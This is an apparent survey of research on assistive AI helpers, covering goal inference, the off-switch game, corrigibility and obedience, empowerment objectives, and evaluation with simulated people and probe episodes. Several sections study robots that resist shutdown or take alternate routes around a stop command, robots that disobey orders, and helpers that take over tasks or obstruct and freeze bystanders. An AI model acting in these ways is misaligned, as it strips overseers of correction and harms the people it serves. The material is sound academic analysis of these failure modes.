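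Eleven people tried this with the simulated arm. On tasks the robot did not know, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with a standard method that took more control as the arm approached the predicted goal. But when the unknown task was to pour from a cup, the standard method scored best on the measure of movement speed, apparently because it dragged users smoothly to the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring. An evaluator who looked only at that measure would have preferred the standard method.

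Giving control back to the user is also risky. Zurek and colleagues note that when a user's input is very noisy, a known goal can look like an unknown one. A person with a severe tremor might therefore lose the robot's help just when they need it.

For assistants based on language models, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the assistance game to goals that nobody specified in advance. This removes the need to foresee every goal, but the assistant still has to think of the right one during the conversation.

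A helper can also fail when its list of possible goals is complete. In a block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the robot knows both possible shapes. The person's shape needs one more block, at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot assumes that people act as though they were building alone, a side block is certain under the person's shape and has a 50% chance under the other. After the person places a side block, the robot's probability for the person's shape rises from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 25%, it rises to only 40%, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds the side block and again completes the wrong shape. The person cannot prevent this when *b* is below one third.

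The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so the robot can infer the right shape from a block placed on the side. Critics worry that this approach may fail if people don't choose actions this way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that the assumption would still make the robot respond more strongly to what people do.

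### When waiting for the person pays

When a robot detects a correction it can't explain, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask or, if a person is physically correcting an assistive robot, discard the correction and carry on. Discarding the correction can keep the robot from learning the wrong thing. When people pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, and the robot knew nothing about the cup's angle, a robot that learned from every push wrongly changed its distance from the table. In a study with 12 people, discounting such pushes brought the robot's path closer to the intended one. But a robot that discards the push ignores the person's correction by design and leaves the cup tilted. Participants' ratings of how well the robot understood them did not differ significantly between the two versions.

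*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot has any reason to let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

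A rational person allows the action only when *U* is positive. Waiting is therefore worth 𝔼[max(*U*, 0)], while the better of the two other options is worth max(𝔼[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worth less, because the person blocks exactly the actions that would do harm. If the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose *U* is either +10 or −10. At 60% confidence that it is +10, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. At 99% confidence the values are 9.8 and 9.9. The original game has no cost of waiting, but a real helper that waits loses time. Subtracting just 0.2 points for this changes the best choice at 99%:

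| Confidence that *U* = +10 | Act at once | Wait, no cost | Wait, cost 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

When the helper's confidence *p* is at least 50%, the benefit of waiting is 10(1 − *p*), which falls to zero as the helper becomes certain. At 97% confidence, the helper in the pepper mill example would value the person's answer at only 0.3 points. But if fetching the cup is actually worth −10, the answer is worth 10.

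The case for waiting is even weaker when the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. If the person answers wrongly 5% of the time and the helper is 60% confident, waiting is worth 5.5 and acting is worth 2. If the helper is 99% confident, waiting is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8, so it should act even if waiting carries no penalty.

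The same arithmetic can make a helper continue after an objection. If it was 99% sure that its action was good, one objection changes the odds to 0.99 × 0.05 to 0.01 × 0.95, or about 5 to 1. The helper is still 84% sure and should continue. A second objection, if it counts as independent evidence, lowers this to about 22%, and the helper should stop. If it had started at 60%, one objection would have been enough. A helper that needs two objections before it stops either has good reason for its confidence or has the wrong model.

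Later papers analyse more general versions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational person leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

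Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Their result assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

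### Wrong models and the case for obedience

The argument for waiting requires the robot's probabilities to be right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they are wrong. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name of the assistance game. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the −50 look like +54 to the robot.

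In 5% of games, the risky action is harmful and the robot has the error, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game, more than the person can make up in the other games. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the robot compares 54 points for continuing with 0 for stopping. Its uncertainty about the person's preferences does not help either, because the risky action looks better under both possibilities.

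If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9 points. But if the robot has another route where the person can't give the command, the faulty robot takes it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, since a correctly working robot would then shut down too and do nothing useful. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a robot that has no incentive to remove or avoid it.

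*cirl corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong discussion, gives a more everyday version of the objection. An AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream could treat a request for chocolate as a bias against admitting a love of vanilla. The discussion also raises the related problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI that has learned everything it can may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. That is harmless if it has learned the right preferences, but not if its model was wrong from the start.

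A helper can also do worse by obeying every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses orders as evidence about what the person wants. The paper proves that if the person ever makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, it gains most with the people who make the most mistakes.

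This advantage can disappear if the model omits something the person cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

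Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each would be the best choice under some set of preferences its model allows. If too many orders fail the check, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results for robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen them for the others.

Carey replies that the test depends on the model it is supposed to check. For example, a robot might be unable to distinguish filing a letter from throwing it away. If it records both actions under one label, the person's orders will always match its predictions, so it will pass the test and then throw the letters away.

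For most assistive agents, a hard-coded stop command still seems worth having. If a robot arm stops by mistake, the person usually loses a few seconds, but an arm that keeps moving when told to stop may hurt someone. The car with the toddler is an exception because stopping is dangerous and the passenger's judgement is poor. A stop command also handles only some corrections. In many others, the person wants the helper to do something differently, and the helper needs a good model of the person to work out what.

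### How a reward can encourage obstruction

Suppose ten blocks remain in a building task, and the helper and the person can each place one per timestep. If they share the work, they finish in five timesteps and place five blocks each. If the helper instead spends two timesteps shutting the person out and then builds alone, the work takes 12 timesteps.

If the helper earns a reward for every correct block, whoever places it, it gets 10 points under both the sharing and the blocking plan, and any time penalty makes the blocking plan worse. If it earns credit only for blocks it places itself, it gets 5 points for sharing the work and 10 for blocking. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' training variants prompted them to warn about this incentive in rewards for a helper's own actions.

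A shared reward can also lead a helper to obstruct the person if it penalizes delay only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99, serving a 20-point soup five timesteps late reduces its value by about 1 point. If the helper would lose more than that by moving out of the person's way, it maximizes the reward by staying where it is. With no discount and no deadline, the delay doesn't reduce the reward at all. The person's irritation doesn't affect the calculation unless the designers include it.

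The reward may also leave out somebody's goal. In a simulated box-pushing game from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant helps one person while a bystander pursues a different goal. One version of the assistant, which can push boxes but not pull them, pushes boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stands on that goal for the rest of the episode. The bystander's loss does not lower the assistant's reward, so it has no incentive to move.

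### From incentives to failure rates

None of these models can show how often real helpers fail. The 99% confidence, the 5% error rate and the 0.2-point penalty for waiting are illustrative, and different values would make the same helper wait or step aside. Training also does not always find the highest-scoring strategy. In the box-pushing game, results varied widely between training runs, and the assistant did not consistently learn to block the bystander even though the incentive was the same each time.

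Different models can also predict the same behaviour. A helper that continues after an objection may be too confident, may discard corrections it can't explain, or may never have detected the objection. Repeating the objection could help separate these causes, since an overconfident helper should eventually give way, unlike one that discards every correction it can't explain. Measuring how common each cause is requires episodes with actual helpers.

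## Experiments with simulated people, broken down by goal

A researcher who simulates the person in an experiment also chooses the person's goal. The researcher can then run the same helper through hundreds of episodes, sort the results by goal or by type of person, and replay the bad episodes step by step.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues' helper can be useful without knowing the person's goal because it tries to increase their **empowerment**, or control over what happens next. In one of their illustrations, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening one of those two and the remaining door gives the person as much empowerment as opening all four.

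The empowerment of a state *s* is

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(\vec a\mid s)}\big[H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid \vec A_T,s)\big]$$

where $\vec A_T$ is a sequence of *T* actions by the person and *S<sub>T</sub>* is the state that follows. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know what the person will do, and the second is what remains once the actions are known. The difference is large if different actions lead to different outcomes, and zero if the actions make no difference. The maximum is over all the ways in which the person could choose their actions.

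In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of end states the person can reach. Suppose *T* is one step and heavy blocks surround the person on all four sides. The person can only stay put, so empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits. If the helper moves one block away, the person can step out or stay put, so empowerment rises to 1 bit. With all four sides open, the person can end up on any of five squares, and empowerment is about 2.3 bits.

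Du and colleagues compared this helper with one that uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal, as in the pepper mill example. In their grid with the heavy blocks, the simulated person heads straight for the goal, and the helper can move any block to an adjacent open space. In one scenario, two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in another, four blocks trap them in the centre.

The experiments also varied the list of possible goals. The goal-inferring helper considered either every square or just two, and the true goal was sometimes missing from the list. Each combination had 100 trials with random goals. A trial counted as a failure if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

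### Failed trials missing from the average

These are the results for a person trapped in the centre. The last column adds the failed trials back in at 1,000 steps each.

| Helper | Success rate | Mean steps, successes only | Mean steps, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from every square | 50% | 2.27 | 501 |
| Infers the goal from two squares, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 | 2.57 |
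| Infers the goal from two squares, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 | 452 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 1.91 |

Du and colleagues averaged steps over successful trials only and reported the success rate beside the average. The helper that inferred the goal from every square failed half the time, but its average includes no penalty for the goals it made unreachable. Someone who read only the steps would conclude that it took less than half as long as the helper that increased empowerment (2.27 steps against 4.8). It even looks faster than the helper with a correct list of two goals, which never failed.

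The average of 501 steps is 0.5 × 2.27 + 0.5 × 1,000, so it depends almost entirely on the time limit. With a limit of 100 steps, it would be about 51. This helper either succeeds within a few steps or never does, so separate figures for the success rate and the time per success are more useful than a single average.

Pooling the scenarios would also hide the problem. The goal-inferring helper succeeded every time when its list was short and correct, but only about half the time when the person was trapped in the centre and the list was long or wrong. With the person in the corner, it succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, depending on the list. Its average over all eight combinations of position and list is 78%, which could be mistaken for a moderate weakness in all of them.

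The success rate does not show what went wrong in the failed trials. Du and colleagues' replays show that the helper had moved a block onto the goal, which led to the standoff described earlier that lasted until the time limit.

In the replay, the person has little room to move while standing beside the block, so pulling it away would increase their empowerment. Du and colleagues therefore suggest that a helper could infer the goal while that works and switch to increasing empowerment when it doesn't. A helper that increases empowerment from the start avoids the standoff but takes about three more steps than one that knows the goal.

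Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation in larger worlds, so Du and colleagues also tested a shortcut that simulates random actions by the person and measures how widely the end states vary. With the goal in the corner, this version succeeded in 99% of trials. It fell short of 100% because the rough estimate occasionally led it to block the goal too. Its successful trials averaged 8.79 steps, but counting the one failure in a hundred as 1,000 steps more than doubles the mean, to 18.7.

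### A copilot that made one pilot worse

Du and colleagues used the shortcut in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site with three thrusters. A program called a copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the landing site. The copilot's reward was

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where *c* sets how much empowerment counts. An ordinary copilot, with *c* = 0, served for comparison.

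They built four simulated pilots, each with a different handicap, trained copilots with them, and tested different pairings of pilot and copilot. The table gives each pilot's landing rate with its best copilot of each kind.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Ordinary copilot | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no actions | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
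| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Average of the four | 5.9% | 13.9% | 22.1% |

On average, the ordinary copilot more than doubled the landing rate, but nearly all of that gain came from the pilot that repeated its actions. The pilot that made random mistakes landed less often with the copilot than alone. A designer who looked only at the average could give this copilot to a person with unsteady hands and make their flying worse.

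Twenty people then flew 50 episodes with each kind of copilot. They landed 33% of the time with the empowerment version and 17% with the ordinary one. In one replayed flight with the ordinary copilot, the craft swings left while the person tries to go right. The empowerment version mostly slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. When Du and colleagues set *c* too high, though, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A stable craft in mid-air has many possible futures, so a copilot that maximises the pilot's control in this sense can keep the pilot from steering towards any of them.

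### Empowerment in larger worlds

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) repeated the grid experiment with 5, 7 and 10 blocks. On the harder grids, Du and colleagues' shortcut did worse than a helper that moved at random. The paper's alternative measures **effective empowerment**, which is how much the person's current action affects later states given how the person actually behaves. It drops the maximum over every way the person could behave, so a neural network can estimate it from recorded play.

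They also tested four helpers in Overcooked with a simulated cook that imitated recorded players:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inferred from play | Du and colleagues' shortcut | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The helper that inferred a reward averaged 35 across the three kitchens, and the random helper averaged 45. They scored about the same in two of the kitchens, and the whole difference comes from the third, Cramped Room. The scores don't show why the reward-inferring helper did so badly there, so someone would have to watch it play in that kitchen to find out.

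Myers and colleagues replay an episode of their own helper in Coordination Ring. One pot is nearly full, but the simulated cook adds an onion to an empty one. The helper then adds an onion to the same pot as the cook. The designers wanted the helper to follow the cook's lead, but an evaluator interested only in points might call this a missed chance to finish a soup.

The paper also connects effective empowerment to how well people achieve their goals:

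$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\bar J$$

Here β is how reliably the person chooses well, and $\bar J$ is the person's return averaged over all the goals they might have. So if the helper raises effective empowerment, the average return can't be very low. The result assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states and that the helper looks far enough ahead.

The guarantee covers only the average over goals, so a helper could satisfy it and still fail completely on one person's goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them with fewer options for travel. A helper that maximised the family's options might try to stop them from having the child. The researchers did not test their method with real people.

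### Why house-building needs three measures

Laidlaw and colleagues' three measures in the Minecraft experiment need to be read together: how much of the house the pair completes, how much the person does, and the helper's share of the building. With an ideal helper, the pair should complete at least as much of the house as the person would alone, while the person does less. Without the helper's share, it is hard to tell whether the helper contributed anything.

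They trained their first helpers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each row below is an average over 1,000 houses that the helper had not seen in training, except the first row, where the simulated builder worked alone.

| Helper | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
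| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Worst PPO variant | 62.4% | 206 | −14.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With the standard PPO helper, the pair finished 71.6% of the house, but the helper built none of it. Without the figure for the builder alone, that score would look like reasonable teamwork. Early in training, the helper usually guessed wrong about where to put a block and lost points for it, so it learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward made learning even harder because it also depended on the simulated person's actions.

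AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal house from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the program uses these predictions to search possible sequences of actions and choose a promising one.

The worst PPO variant has a negative share because it did more damage than good. If the helper's share was −14.4% and the pair still finished 62.4%, the simulated builder must have contributed 76.8%, six points more than when it worked alone. The builder repaired a little under half of the damage and took only six extra actions on average. An evaluator who looked only at the action count would see a 3% rise and might not investigate.

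A lower action count can also be misleading. With another PPO variant, the person's actions fell from 200 to 194, but the pair finished less of the house, only 68.2%.

The three measures together cannot distinguish help from takeover. A helper that builds the whole house while the owner watches would get the best possible result on each of them, and the data would not show if the owner had been looking forward to building the roof. Laidlaw and colleagues warn about a similar problem with rewarding a helper only for its own actions. A helper that learned to keep the person from building would lower the person's action count and raise its own share, just as a good helper does. Both their best and worst PPO variants used this kind of reward.

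To detect takeover, an evaluator would need to know which parts of the house the person wanted to build themselves. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, where the designer could give the simulated builder extra points for being the one to place the roof, like the value *v<sub>i</sub>* of icing the cake, and count how often the helper placed it first.

### The check with real builders

The 16 participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study each built one house five times. The first build was practice. The other four were in varying order: one alone, one with AssistanceZero, one with a helper trained by imitation, and one with an experienced human player. Participants could see the plan of the house, but the helpers could not. The researchers told participants nothing about the helpers, including whether they differed.

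On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained helper at 1.7, and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero had also done better in simulation. With the simulated builder used for this comparison, the imitation-trained helper reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 241, and AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. The share of the house completed was similar, at 90.4% with the imitation-trained helper and 92.6% with AssistanceZero.

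Participants' comments described an ability that the three measures leave out, which is learning from corrections. They were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke others of the same kind. By the action count, Laidlaw and colleagues' episode in which the helper built the walls too high is worse than one without the mistake. But it also shows that the helper responds to corrections, which can't be seen in an episode without mistakes.

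The study provides limited evidence about takeover. Participants copied a house that the researchers assigned, so most had little reason to feel possessive about the roof. People building a house of their own design might rate the same helper differently.

### When help for one person obstructs another

In all of these experiments, the helper shares the world with one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander, someone the helper is not trying to help. In a later revision of the paper, titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a box-pushing helper stood on the bystander's goal.

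In one grid, a box traps the user in a corner next to a narrow hallway. The helper frees the user by pushing the box, which then blocks the hallway and shuts the bystander in. Stepping aside without pushing the box would help the user just as much. The helper could also pull the box back afterwards, but its reward gives it no incentive to. The user and the bystander each earn a separate reward for reaching a goal and can both stand on the same goal square, so they are not competing.

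In another grid, the helper had no body but could freeze the bystander for four timesteps. Freezing the bystander increased the user's empowerment, perhaps because the two people could not walk through each other, so the helper learned to do it more and more even though nobody rewarded it for freezing.

To test whether this depended on the goals, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the goal and a key that people had to collect first. The helper reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway itself, where the helper could not push the box across. An average over all 110 would have shown that bystanders lost influence, but only the breakdown shows that the result depended on the layout of the hallway.

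The revised paper used a wider range of generated layouts, which varied in their walls and starting positions. The generator kept only layouts in which the bystander could reach a goal at the start. Helping one person reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of these layouts, depending on what the helper could do and what its training rewarded. The researchers inspected individual episodes and found that helpers had closed narrow passages, stood on goals, frozen bystanders or left them trapped. The percentages don't show which of these happened, and a designer would need a different fix for each.

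The revised paper defines the loss as

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_R)$$

where *J<sub>B</sub>* is the bystander's total expected empowerment, π<sub>R</sub> is the trained helper and π<sub>ref</sub> is a helper used for comparison. Suppose that some actions increase the user's empowerment but cost the bystander at least δ each time, and that the trained helper's excess use of them adds up to η. If everything else the helper does differently benefits the bystander by at most ε, the loss is at least ηδ − ε. With η = 4, δ = 0.5 and ε = 1, for example, the bystander loses at least 1. Small harms can therefore add up even if no single action looks serious.

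One possible remedy is to reward the helper for the empowerment of both people. In the 106 grids where the original helper had harmed the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the setting; a hospital, for example, might accept a slower delivery robot if it kept the corridors open for everyone else.

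The percentages do not estimate how often robots obstruct people in real buildings. The problem cannot arise everywhere, so Yang and colleagues chose worlds with narrow passages and users who start out trapped. The bystanders also follow fixed shortest-path rules, so they never ask the helper to move.

### Scores with unfamiliar partners

Researchers often test a helper with the same simulated partner it trained with. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, instead tested every pairing of agents from separate training runs and put the scores in a grid. The diagonal shows scores for partners that trained together, and the other squares show scores for partners that did not.

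One test was a version of Overcooked in which the pair earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot. Each agent also lost 0.2 points when it moved and 2 when it bumped into the other. Pairs that had trained together with a standard algorithm scored well, but the scores of pairs that had not trained together formed a checkerboard of good and bad results. In each training run, one agent had learned to do the work while the other stood still to avoid losing points, so when two idle agents were paired, neither cooked.

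The diagonal contains only the scores of pairs that trained together, so it cannot show how agents perform with other partners. Suppose ten training runs each produce a left-hand cook and a right-hand cook. In five runs the left-hand cook does all the work, and in the other five the right-hand cook does. Each original pair contains one worker, so all ten score well. But if every left-hand cook plays with every right-hand cook, 25 of the 100 pairings contain two idle cooks.

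Qu and colleagues reduced the problem by training each agent against a partner who might let it down. The agent maximises

$$\min_{p}\Big[U(x,p)+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,y)\Big]$$

where *x* is its own strategy, *y* is its partner's actual strategy and *p* is an imagined one. *U* is the expected score, and KL measures how far the imagined partner departs from the real one. A larger τ makes big departures cheaper. An agent that stands still then has to reckon with a partner who also stops working, so it learns to contribute. At τ = 10 the checkerboard disappeared, and the training pairs did better too. In a game of tag the same method cost a little performance with familiar partners but made scores with strangers much more stable.

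These agents know the goal, so they are not strictly assistive agents, but tests of assistants can have the same flaw. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested chat assistants with several simulated users. Assistants trained with a language model playing the user were competitive only when tested with that same simulated user. They trailed an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator by at most 1.0 point of reward in tests with role-playing models, and by 2.2 points in tests with the fine-tuned simulator. Earlier studies had mostly reported results with the training partner, which makes such a gap hard to see.

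### What simulated people leave out

Building a simulated person who acts like a real one is difficult even for simple tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders with real people working alone. After three minutes, real people had finished 25% of the house, while a builder trained only to maximise reward had finished 79% and one trained only to imitate recorded players had finished 9%. The closest match combined imitation with planning and reached 26%. Helpers trained with the reward-maximising builders did worst when tested with all eight builders, probably because they had adapted to partners that never hesitate.

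Du and colleagues' simulated person matches people's speed but not their reactions. It stands beside the misplaced block for the rest of the 1,000 steps, while a real person would soon get annoyed and might point at the block, walk in a circle or leave. The 50% failure rate may therefore be too high for people who can signal that something is wrong. But counting each failure as 1,000 lost steps leaves out the annoyance and the chance that the person will refuse to use the helper again.

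People also adapt to a helper. They might learn to keep it away from the roof, or stop correcting it because correction never works. The simulated builder in the Minecraft study, however, kept the same rules throughout the helper's training. It also predicted real people's actions less accurately when they played with a helper, the situation it was meant to simulate, than when they built alone.

Some newer simulations include more of this variety. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that give advice while watching a simulated person cook, tidy a home or change phone settings. A language model plays the person, with instructions that set skill, speed, trust in AI and tolerance of interruptions to one of three levels each, giving 81 possible personalities. A script also makes the person forget steps, use wrong ingredients or change plans. The best assistant,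 Claude Opus 5.5, helped its users finish 53.5% of tasks in time.

The simulation also counts the assistant's thinking time. In the household tasks, each step takes 1.2 seconds, and the person can move up to a metre in that time. If the assistant takes five seconds to reply, its advice arrives five steps late, when the person may already be in another room. A test that pauses the world while the assistant thinks would miss this failure.

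But Zheng and colleagues' simulated person has information that a real one lacks. The language model playing the person receives a script that identifies each deliberate mistake as a test of the assistant, and it then judges whether the assistant has spotted the mistake. A real cook who has forgotten the salt doesn't know it, and may dismiss a correct warning or accept a wrong one. The designers also decide in advance which simulated users will dislike interruptions. In a check with real participants, the automatic score for interaction quality agreed with their preferences 78.5% of the time, which is good enough only for rough comparisons between assistants.

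Some results depend less on the choice of simulated person. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) used four different language models to simulate the person and found that the number of tasks an assistant passed changed by at most 3 out of 36. The same assistant came first with all four models and with each of three real participants. However, the simulated people's role was to follow the assistant's instructions, which left them little room to resist, lose patience or insist on doing something their own way. The agreement is therefore better evidence for the ranking of assistants than for the realism of the simulated people.

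Wanting to do the task oneself is probably the hardest of these things to simulate well. A programmer can easily add points for it, as in the roof example, but has to choose how many points and for which parts. Those values have to come from real people, and they may change during an episode, such as when someone who wanted to build the whole roof gets tired halfway through.

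## Scripted test episodes and goals that change midway

An evaluator can test how a helper reacts to one event by scripting the event, deciding beforehand what a good helper would do, and checking whether the helper does it. This is called a **probe episode**, and it doesn't require a simulated person who is realistic in every way. Programmers do something similar with unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for a specific awkward input. Knott and colleagues adapted unit testing to Overcooked.

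### Building a suite of probes

They started with a list of situations a helper should handle, such as plates left all over the counters or a partner who has stopped playing. They turned each one into a starting position, a rule for the partner's behaviour, and a response that any observer would recognise as right, with a time limit. They dropped any situation for which they could not find such a response. They then watched trained agents play, joined in, behaved in ways most people wouldn't, and added tests for the problems they found.

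The tests fall into three classes:

| Class | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Unusual state | The helper is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| Partner's behaviour | The helper is blocking the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Partner's behaviour | The partner is blocking the dispenser that the helper needs | Take the object from a counter |
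| Partner's behaviour, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Partner's behaviour, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

In one version of the blocked path, the partner is carrying a soup and insists on delivering it, so the helper has to give way. The last class requires the helper to remember what the partner did earlier.

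A trained agent may pass a test and then fail it when an irrelevant plate moves by one square. Each situation therefore has several versions, with objects and players in different places. Knott and colleagues ran 50 episodes and reported the share passed as the score. If an agent passes half the time, 50 episodes give a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences on a single test could be due to chance.

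They also checked the tests with a hand-programmed planner, which they expected to behave sensibly in most situations. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual states, 95% of those on the partner's behaviour and 75% of those meant to require memory. The planner has no memory apart from a rule for getting unstuck, so an agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests without remembering anything.

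### When test scores and rewards disagree

None of the agents that Knott and colleagues trained scored above 65%. The researchers suspected that an agent has little reason to explore once it has found a good routine, and so performs badly when a partner brings it into an unfamiliar state. They therefore started some training episodes from positions recorded in games between people.

This raised scores in almost every class of test. But average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed level for agents trained with imitations of human players, and decreased for agents trained with planners. A developer who looked only at reward would have seen no reason to use the method.

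Conversely, training with a mixture of imitators and planners gave a higher average reward than training with imitators alone, but about the same test scores. The gain came entirely from one of the four kitchens, which has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time.

The largest gap is between two of the simulated people themselves, which Knott and colleagues put through the same tests:

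| Simulated person | Unusual states | Partner's behaviour | With memory | Average score with other simulated partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates recorded players | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to recorded play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner's score with other partners is only 8% higher than the imitator's, but it passes almost four times as many of the tests with unusual states. Ordinary games rarely reach those states, so the imitator's weakness there lowers its score only slightly.

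### Taking over from an idle partner

A probe's usefulness depends on whether its stated right answer is correct. An agent passes if it takes over a motionless partner's tasks. This makes sense if the partner has left the keyboard, but Knott and colleagues also mention partners who stay put because they are thinking. Someone who pauses to plan the next soup may be annoyed if the agent delivers it first. Likewise, a partner who seems to act at random might be a beginner trying out the controls, and an agent that does everything would leave them little chance to practise.

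A helper could therefore score well on these tests because it takes over too readily. An evaluator could check for this by adding a second probe in which the partner pauses for ten timesteps and then walks towards the soup. In this probe, the helper should leave the soup alone. A helper that passes both probes can distinguish a pause from an absence, or at least waits a reasonable time before it acts.

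### A probe for a change of mind

None of the tests listed in the table involves a partner who changes goals. Suppose a person is putting six items on a table in a simulated apartment. The helper knows that all six belong on the same table, but not whether that is the kitchen table (goal A) or the coffee table (goal B).

The person starts with goal A, and the helper puts a plate on the kitchen table. The person switches to goal B at step 40, picks up the plate, and puts it on the coffee table at step 44. The person might have picked up the plate for another reason, such as to wipe it, but putting it on the coffee table rules out goal A, so timing starts at step 44.

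The script also has to cover what the person does next. They keep bringing items to the coffee table, and if the helper puts anything on the kitchen table, they move it to the coffee table too. The person has to react to the helper's mistakes, so a recording of fixed moves would not work.

The correct response is to take nothing more to the kitchen table after a grace period of ten steps, and to start bringing items to the coffee table. The evaluator records:

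- the number of steps from the start of the clock until the helper stops serving goal A
- the number of actions the person needs to undo the helper's later mistakes
- the number of relapses, meaning returns to goal A after at least 20 steps without serving it
- the number of steps until the helper first does something useful for goal B

The return is 100 points for a finished table minus 0.25 points per step. Each of these three helpers has put one plate on the kitchen table before the switch, and three items are left for it to carry afterwards:

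| | Prompt helper | Stubborn helper | Frozen helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until it stops serving A | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| Actions the person needs to undo mistakes | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Relapses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps until it first helps with B | 12 | Never | Never |
| Last step of the episode | 100 | 124 | 124 |
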